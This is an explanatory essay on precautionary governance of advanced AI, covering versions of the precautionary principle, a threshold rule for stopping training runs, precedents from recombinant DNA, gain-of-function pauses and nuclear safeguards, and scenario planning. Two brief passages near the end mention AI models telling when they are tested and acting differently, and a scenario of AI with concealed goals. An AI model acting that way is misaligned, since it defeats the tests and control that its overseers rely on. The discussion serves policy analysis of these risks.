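# Precautionary governance of advanced AI: scenarios, testing, and ways to pause or stop dangerous systems

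## What precaution means when the harm could be catastrophic

Precautionary governance of advanced AI means trying to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence before anyone can prove that one is coming. The feared catastrophes include weapons that people build with AI's help and a loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers. Proposed measures range from mandatory safety tests to a worldwide halt. *Advanced AI Governance*, a research survey, lists temporary and permanent pauses among policy proposals, along with licences for developers and new international agreements.

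The idea behind precaution, "better safe than sorry", entered policy through environmental and health regulation. Regulators often waited for proof that a substance was harmful, and the proof came late. Asbestos is a standard example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

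A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. Developers build or improve a model by training it, which means using a very large body of data to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs get better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a safeguard, a review or a stop, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. These distinctions determine what a restriction on AI covers. For example, a ban on large training runs does not stop inference on existing models, and a ban on release still allows the developer to use the model internally.

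### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out one excuse but commits governments to little, since a government still complies if it declines to act because the measure costs too much or because it finds the threat implausible.

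The older, strong form of the precautionary principle appears in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not go ahead while people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. A widely publicised later version came out of the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Applied to AI, this means the developer must show that a model is safe before going ahead. Critics often take this as a demand for certainty, which no developer could meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a misreading, because the developer has to prove safety only to a certain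 standard, and the dispute is over what that standard should be. Shifting the burden also changes who looks for harm, because a company that may sell its product until somebody else proves harm has a reason not to investigate.

Joe Carlsmith comes close to the strong form in an essay on restraining AI development. He is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. He argues that if a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, the company should have to present a safety case (a documented argument that its system is safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also argues that it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards.

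A third version applies only where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, divides it into two parts. When regulators face irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against that case. He gives three reasons for the second part in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006): people sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely, politicians put off measures that have immediate costs and distant benefits, and some dangers can't be assigned usable probabilities.

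The option argument goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that a reversible choice has extra value when better information may arrive later. Loggers who spare a rainforest this year can still cut it next year, but they can't restore it once it is cut. A pause in AI development looks like the reversible choice, since a government can lift it, while nobody can recall a dangerous model that thieves have copied. The argument can also favor acting now, because inaction removes options too. If countries delay cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, the extra gases stay in the air for a century or more.

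### The evidence dilemma

Acting early risks needless or wrong measures, but waiting for clear evidence risks acting too late. Scientific panels on AI call this the evidence dilemma. Statisticians call an alarm about a danger that doesn't exist a false positive, and a missed danger a false negative. Researchers normally guard harder against false positives because a false finding contaminates later work. Several philosophers of risk think regulators should do the opposite, since failing to identify a poison does more damage than warning about a harmless substance.

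One objection is that leaning either way distorts beliefs. Officials who always give extra weight to frightening evidence, for example, will end up with a false picture of the world. Toxicologists avoid this problem when they set limits for humans. They take the dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, without having to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. The factor is a default that better data can replace. A regulator could similarly treat an untested AI model as dangerous under the rules without holding a firm view about whether it is.

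The dilemma is unusually difficult for a one-off catastrophe, because conclusive evidence might come only when the catastrophe happens. Somebody has to decide how probable the harm must be, short of proof, to justify acting.

### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a government must decide whether to stop a training run. Call *p* the probability that the run would end in catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and assume for now that a stop would fully prevent the harm. If the government stops a harmless run, it loses *C*, the cost of a needless stop: delayed medicines, idle machines, lost income. If it lets a dangerous run continue, it loses *M*. This is a net figure, the damage from the catastrophe minus what the stop would have cost. Measured against the best choice in each situation, the losses are:

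| | Harm was coming | No harm was coming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | *C* |
| Carry on | *M* | 0 |

Stopping is a mistake only when no harm was coming, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The expected loss from carrying on is *p* × *M*. Stopping is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, and gathering the terms in *p* gives:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If stopping a harmless run causes a loss of 1 (*C* = 1) and continuing a dangerous one causes a loss of 99 (*M* = 99), the government should stop a run when the probability that it is dangerous is above 1%. At 3%, continuing has an expected loss of 2.97 and stopping has one of 0.97. At 0.5%, continuing has an expected loss of 0.495 and stopping has one of 0.995, so the run should continue. A government that stopped every run at 3% would be stopping harmless ones 97 times in 100, but stopping would still have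 the lower expected loss, so a false alarm doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

It is optimistic to assume that a stop fully works, because developers may move abroad or carry on in secret. Let *e* be the share of the risk that the stop removes, and suppose the stop costs the same whether or not harm was coming. The threshold becomes *C* / (*e* × (*C* + *M*)). A stop that removes half the risk is then justified only if the probability of harm is above 2%, and one that removes a tenth only if it is above 10%.

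A stop may also create risks. Carlsmith worries most about international restraint that concentrates power in a few hands and about restraint that unwisely cedes ground to authoritarian governments. A pause could also create a compute overhang, in which unused computing power builds up and allows a sudden advance afterwards. If the stop adds a probability *r* of an equally large catastrophe, the threshold rises to (*C* / (*C* + *M*) + *r*) / *e*. If the stop removes half the original risk but adds one percentage point, the government should wait until the probability of catastrophe reaches 4%. If it adds five points, the threshold is 12%. Once *r* is larger than *p* × *e*, the stop does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

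Stopping can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether others stop too. In a toy example with numbers invented for illustration, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country stops alone and its rival continues, the risk rises from 50% to 60%, but if both stop, it falls to 10%.

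The weak point of the calculation is *p*, because nobody has accident statistics for superintelligence. Some theorists also doubt that expected losses mean much for events outside normal human experience. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible loss from having chosen wrongly is smallest. In the table above, it favours stopping whenever *M* exceeds *C*, whether *p* is one in a billion or one in two. Ignoring probabilities in this way is hard to accept as a general policy, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner confines maximin to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

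AI does not easily meet the second condition, because many people care a lot about what they might gain from it. Carlsmith himself counts delaying the benefits of safe superintelligence as a real loss. The decision therefore still depends on the probability of catastrophe. The threshold formula is useful even with rough numbers. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% may find that they agree about a given stop, or that they actually disagree about whether it would work.

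### Objections and replies

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the strong form of the precautionary principle. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction, because there are risks on all sides. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power pushes countries towards coal. The expense of a rule can also lead to deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. For example, a tighter arsenic limit for American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually, or more than 100. On the lowest estimate he cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule might also have caused nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein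 doesn't endorse that estimate, but his argument requires only that it could be right, because the strong form applies whenever harm is possible. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) says that the strong form leads "in no directions at all".

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein has picked an easy target. The economist Alan Randall argues that Sunstein's critique tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. The first charge is a little unfair, since Sunstein does require some minimal scientific plausibility, but the second is stronger. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation at all, and that the rules that did exist were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products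 containing saccharin. Delay after early warnings, by contrast, had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. Steel's history supports testing AI models more than it supports a worldwide halt, which would be broad and expensive.

Sunstein does not object to the weak form, and his own catastrophe-only version avoids the paralysis charge as long as only one option carries a catastrophic risk. People dispute whether this is true of AI. If a halt could give a tyrant decisive power, both options carry a catastrophic risk, and the regulator must again compare *p* with *r*.

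Max More rejects precaution more thoroughly in *The Proactionary Principle*, which he wrote after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that championed technological progress. More puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He would deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, count the benefits lost through restriction, and consider restrictions only when a harm has significant probability and severity. He argues that people learn by acting, and that if earlier generations had lived by the precautionary principle, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

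Trial and error works when people survive the error and can learn from it, as doctors did after X-rays injured people. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so a threat of extinction that must be proven before it gets priority will get priority too late. More's double test also conflicts with the rule above, under which a 2% chance of harm can justify a stop if the loss is large enough. These objections don't apply to his demand to count forgone benefits, which increases *C* in the formula.

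People's views on the burden of proof may depend on what they have to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) uses fossil fuels as an example. Companies benefit from acting early without bearing the full burden of contamination, while people worried about their water are better off if everyone waits for more certainty. This is a reason to be wary of letting either group set the standard alone.

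### Five questions for any restriction

Randall gives precaution a general form: if there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, apply a remedy more potent than *R*. Setting these thresholds for AI, and making the rule work among rival companies and states, requires answering five questions.

1. What triggers action? It could be a capability threshold, an amount of training compute, an accident, or the judgement of experts.
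2. Who decides? A developer that judges its own model has the most information and the strongest motive to continue. An outside body has the reverse problem.
3. What stops? Training, use inside the company and public release are separate activities, and a restriction may cover one and leave the others alone.
4. How does anyone check compliance? This is the problem of verification, and it is hardest where a party that cheats could gain a decisive lead.
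5. What ends the restriction? A pause needs a condition for restarting, such as a date or a safety result. Even the proactionary side asks for something similar: the revised text of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) includes a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit their choice once conditions may have changed.

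## The precedents: research moratoria in biology and inspection of nuclear weapons

People who want limits on advanced AI often point out that scientists and governments have restricted dangerous technology before. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped paying for certain virus research in 2014. Inspectors have counted other countries' uranium and plutonium for more than half a century, and a worldwide network of instruments monitors for nuclear tests. These measures differed greatly on the five questions, and some worked much better than others.

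### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what is called recombinant DNA. They copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Recombinant DNA that escaped from a lab might therefore spread. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk, and a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg replied with an open letter in July 1974.

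Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group also advised researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or never happen. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

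Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium or the job of checking compliance. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nevertheless calls it "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That is a strong claim without monitoring, but it is plausible because few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result. The eleven signatories also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, so the people asking for restraint were giving up experiments of their own.

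The pause led to a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, attended by 134 scientists according to Time's *Doomsday* and 150 according to the National Library of Medicine. They met to decide whether to end the pause, and they replaced most of it with graded safety rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks at negative pressure, so that air leaked in rather than out, and they showered every time they left.

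The conference participants also agreed on a second kind of barrier, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought this could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

Berg and his co-authors wanted strict standards at the start, which scientists would tighten or relax as they learned more. They listed open questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and asked for research on them. Their statement dealt only with accidents and did not mention people who might use the technique to make weapons.

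The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA in June 1976 that bound the researchers it funded. Private companies could ignore them, though many chose to comply. Evidence over the next few years was mostly reassuring. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH loosened its rules in steps from 1978 and had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments by the early 1980s. The framework still exists, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace it with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk research.

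The broad deferral lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments, so even a low probability of serious harm could justify it. This holds even though no epidemic of engineered bacteria ever came and a sceptic can fairly call the episode a false alarm.

Commercial pressure was also low at first. The Asilomar participants noted that nobody had yet put the technique to practical use. But Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 one of these groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the clones.

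### Gain-of-function research: a pause on government money

Gain-of-function research modifies a pathogen to give it a new or stronger trait, such as the ability to spread more easily. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* traces the public dispute to 2012, when two groups made headlines by enabling H5N1 bird flu to pass through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed.

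The government imposed the next pause in 2014, after one federal laboratory mishandled anthrax and another mishandled bird flu. On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for any project that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

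The pause was only partly mandatory. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped ongoing work under contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for scientists working on grants. It encouraged privately funded laboratories to join. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to judge whether the pause applied to their experiments. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that many researchers were unsure how to proceed.

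Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports a final count of 21 paused projects, 10 of which later received money through exemptions. Almost half of the research that the government had identified as dangerous enough to stop therefore went ahead after case-by-case review. The totals alone don't show whether officials used the exemptions sensibly or the pause let too much research through.

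The pause was supposed to end once the government had adopted a new policy, which officials planned to do in less than a year but which took 38 months. They had allowed six months for expert advice, but the advisory board took 20, finishing in June 2016 after it had commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. They had allowed three months for writing the policy, which took another 18. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017. The pause could end once the decision-making process was finished, whether or not anyone had shown that the experiments were safe, and the officials running that process had no binding deadline.

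The policy that replaced the pause sent proposals for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists the policy's eight criteria, including that the risks are justified, the laboratory is capable, and no safer method would answer the scientific question equally well.

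Supporters of the research were relieved. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, argued that evolution would produce dangerous strains anyway and that scientists had to stay ahead of it. For example, if two flu mutations have appeared in separate birds, a virologist can combine them in the laboratory and learn whether a virus with both would spread between people. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments had raised concerns, planned to resubmit proposals that the moratorium had put on hold.

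The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought such experiments risked starting a pandemic and had done almost nothing to improve preparedness for one. He called the new policy "a small step forward" because it at least created a formal review, but he saw a flaw in the criterion about safer alternatives. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can provide a certain answer, so the proposal will always meet the criterion. Lipsitch also doubted that the answer was very useful, since every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended.

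HHS later reported in a notice that three projects had gone through the review, so either very little research was dangerous or very little reached the panel. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, but it never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, the President signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the policy.

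The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026 and is much stricter. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work outright, with no end date, although officials must review the policy at least every four years. The 2014 pause named three types of virus, whereas the new ban covers any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment, or recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban applies to any experiment that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes.

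Scientists must state in writing whether the rules cover their proposals. A new review body examines borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that the rules don't apply. The policy describes this body as independent, but the agencies that fund the research will set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Laboratories that take no federal money don't face this penalty, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation.

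Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He particularly liked the case-by-case treatment of grey areas, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. Under the policy, for instance, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy is planned to start in mid-November 2026. It also quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

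After more than a decade, experts still disagree about whether gain-of-function experiments are worth doing, and each new policy has reopened the argument. At Asilomar, by contrast, nearly everyone wanted the research to continue and disagreed about how to do it safely. Gain-of-function experiments are also hard to detect from outside because a modest laboratory can do them. The government therefore relies heavily on scientists to report their own work, and it threatens to withdraw their funding if they don't comply.

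### Nuclear safeguards: counting material against a deadline

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections and the accounting behind them are called safeguards. They are meant to detect in good time whether a country has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use.

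A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. The IAEA combines it with a conversion time, an estimate of how long a country would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The conversion time guides how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion.

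| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

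The reasoning is that an alarm is useful only if other countries still have time to react. The goals don't fully ensure this time, because a country that diverted plutonium metal could have bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline for detecting the loss. In the 1990s analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also criticized the quantities. They argued that a skilled designer needs far less than 8 kg of plutonium and that the IAEA should cut the figure to 1 kg.

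Inspectors check compliance by accounting for nuclear material. They take what a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left. Anything still missing is "material unaccounted for". This is easy at a power station, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or over 260 kg, for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. They therefore also use cameras and seals, and watch how the plant operates.

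When inspectors suspect a violation, the IAEA's board of 35 countries decides what to do and can report the country to the United Nations Security Council. The restriction has no planned end, but a country can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

Failures in Iraq and North Korea shaped the system. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking the material it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, but countries can choose whether to sign it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium didn't add up. Other governments had years of warning but failed to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

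Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspections helped keep the number down, but so did American security guarantees and the expense of building bombs. Inspectors had important advantages. Everyone had seen what the weapons do, physicists agreed about which materials matter, and enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes specialised plants.

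### Where breakout time comes from

Arms-control experts in the 1970s used "breakout" to mean a country's sudden escape from the limits of a treaty, especially a treaty on missile defences. In the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, "breakout time" came to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from its existing machines and stocks. It didn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself.

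The calculation divides the work remaining by the rate of work. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. To produce 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, a country that starts with natural uranium needs about 5,400 units if its waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 older centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.9 units a year, for a total of about 4,550. At that rate, Iran would need about 14 months. It could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at 3.67% enrichment. Enriching that stock had already taken about 940 units of work, so using it would cut the time to just under 12 months. The negotiators' target was at least a year.

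The formula also shows why stockpiles matter so much. A country that starts with uranium enriched to 60% needs only about 60 more units if it leaves a lot of uranium-235 in the waste. The same 5,060 centrifuges could in theory do that in five days. The deal broke down despite good verification and a carefully calculated safety margin. The United States left in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

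### The test-ban network: monitoring before the treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It still isn't in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, haven't. Its monitoring network has already been running for years.

In 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and outlined a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. New data soon made the Americans doubt that such a network could tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where governments could reliably detect them, but allowed them underground.

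In 1976 a group of seismologists from several countries, working under the disarmament talks in Geneva, began to design a system for sharing earthquake data. They ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, so the diplomats who wrote the 1996 treaty had a tested design. After countries signed, a commission in Vienna began building the permanent network, with 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned. Seismic stations record ground shaking, and hydrophones pick up the sound of explosions in the oceans. Some of the other stations detect sound too low for humans to hear, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

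The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, anywhere on Earth. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was about 15 times as powerful. In October 2006, when the network was just over half complete, more than 20 of its stations recorded North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

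A country might hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, American scientists found that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Digging such a cavity in secret and keeping radioactive gas from leaking out are difficult, but the monitoring network could still miss very small tests. Supporters of the treaty reply that a country learns little from tests that small. Opponents in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999, doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

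The treaty's strongest tool is inspection of the suspected site, but this requires a vote of its executive council, which won't exist until the treaty is in force. For now, countries just declare that they won't test, and they can change their minds. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 the network recorded nuclear tests only by North Korea. The established nuclear powers lost little by stopping, which made a ban easier for them to support. They had already run dozens or hundreds of tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations.

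### How far the comparison with AI goes

Large AI training runs look easier to police than virus research. They need data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Few companies can design or make those chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones. A list of everyone who could train a frontier model would be much shorter than a list of everyone who could modify a flu virus. AI resembles uranium enrichment in this respect, which is why proposals for an AI treaty borrow from the IAEA.

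The comparison with nuclear inspection weakens once a model has been trained. The IAEA's accounting can reveal a theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the stock it was taken from. An AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and running the copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. Inspectors who arrive a month late can still look for missing plutonium, but by then a copied model may be running in several countries. A regime modeled on nuclear inspection would therefore have to detect a dangerous model before or during training, or rely on the developer's computer security afterwards.

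Commercial rivalry is probably the biggest difference from Asilomar. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the two and concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The insulin race of 1977 suggests that commercial rivalry affected biologists too. But Berg's colleagues risked losing only a few months and perhaps a discovery, while an AI company that stops alone risks losing its customers and investors to a competitor, and its government may worry about falling behind another country. The American government influenced biologists mainly through research funding, which gives it little influence over companies that raise billions from private investors.

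There is also no AI equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235. That figure is open to dispute, but it rests on physics that doesn't change. Regulators can set a limit on training compute, which is easy to measure, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They could instead use capability thresholds, which are closer to the danger but harder to define. Biologists have faced the same choice. The 2014 list of three viruses was clear and narrow, and the 2026 list of outcomes is broad and open to interpretation.

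Asilomar worked partly because the scientists knew what would let them continue. They could weaken the bacteria, test whether the bacteria survived, and relax the rules if the results were good. AI researchers have no comparable procedure for a system that might act against its makers' wishes. An AI model may also be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently, which bacteria can't do. A pause that lasts "until we know it is safe" could therefore continue indefinitely, while one that ends when officials adopt a policy, as the US pause on funding gain-of-function research did in 2017, could end without making anything safer.

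Safeguards also apply mainly to countries that don't have nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain kept theirs under the treaty, and they had good reasons to want other countries inspected. An agreement to stop the most advanced AI development would bind the leaders first, chiefly the United States and China. The test ban is a closer precedent because it restrains the nuclear powers themselves, but several of them still haven't ratified it 30 years later.

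The history suggests that restrictions imposed without a disaster tend to be small, though not that governments must wait for one. In 1974, biologists asked for a short pause on two kinds of experiment, though no accident had prompted them. The 2014 pause followed laboratory accidents, and nuclear safeguards came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A worldwide halt to AI development before any catastrophe would go further than any of these precedents.

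The seismologists' approach is easier to copy. They spent 20 years testing instruments and agreeing on how to share data while their governments were still arguing about whether to have a treaty. Engineers could do the same for AI by developing ways to check what a data centre is doing, and rival governments could let them start without first agreeing on a limit.

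## Planning with scenarios and crisis exercises

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe several plausible futures and ask which measures would work acceptably in all of them, whereas forecasters ask which future is most likely. The two approaches can lead to different advice. For example, a city that expects a dry decade will want its reservoir full, but if floods are also plausible, it might leave some room in the reservoir to protect houses, even though it would then have less water in a drought.

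Governments can't sensibly plan for an average of the plausible futures for AI, because those futures differ so widely. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence can't rule out either a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025 or AI that broadly surpasses humans by 2030.

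### Building futures and testing policies against them

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set of British scenarios from 2023, explains how officials build scenarios. They start with "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a lot and are hard to predict. The 2026 set has six: how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 between plausible extremes for 2030.

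The 2023 team worked with five uncertainties. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 2⁵ = 32 possible futures, too many to be useful. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update kept the method, separated job losses from adoption, and rewrote all the stories.

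The next step is to test a policy in each future. The British scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies. The table below shows this for two measures. The futures come from the Government Office for Science, but the verdicts are only illustrative.

| Future in 2030 | Safety tests before release | A halt to large training runs |
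| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn: progress slows and defences mostly keep up | Cheap, but finds few serious dangers | Delays modest benefits and prevents little harm |
| Open Frontier: progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best | Loses its force once users strip out the safeguards | Comes too late for models already in circulation |
| Augmented Growth: AI can do most remote work, people stay in charge, allies share safety standards | Works where countries comply | Gives up an economic boom |
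| Transformation Economy: similar AI, two dominant American companies, high unemployment | Few companies to test, but none of them British | Few companies to police, but hardly any international cooperation |
| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has concealed goals | May miss the concealed goals | Could prevent the worst if the US and China both stop |

Neither measure does well in all five futures. Better defences against cyberattacks would help in every one, so a planner looking for robust measures would rank them first. But they might make little difference in Take-Off, where AI systems already have significant control over critical systems. Looking for measures that work everywhere tends to favour mild ones, which can fail in the one future where failure is irreversible.

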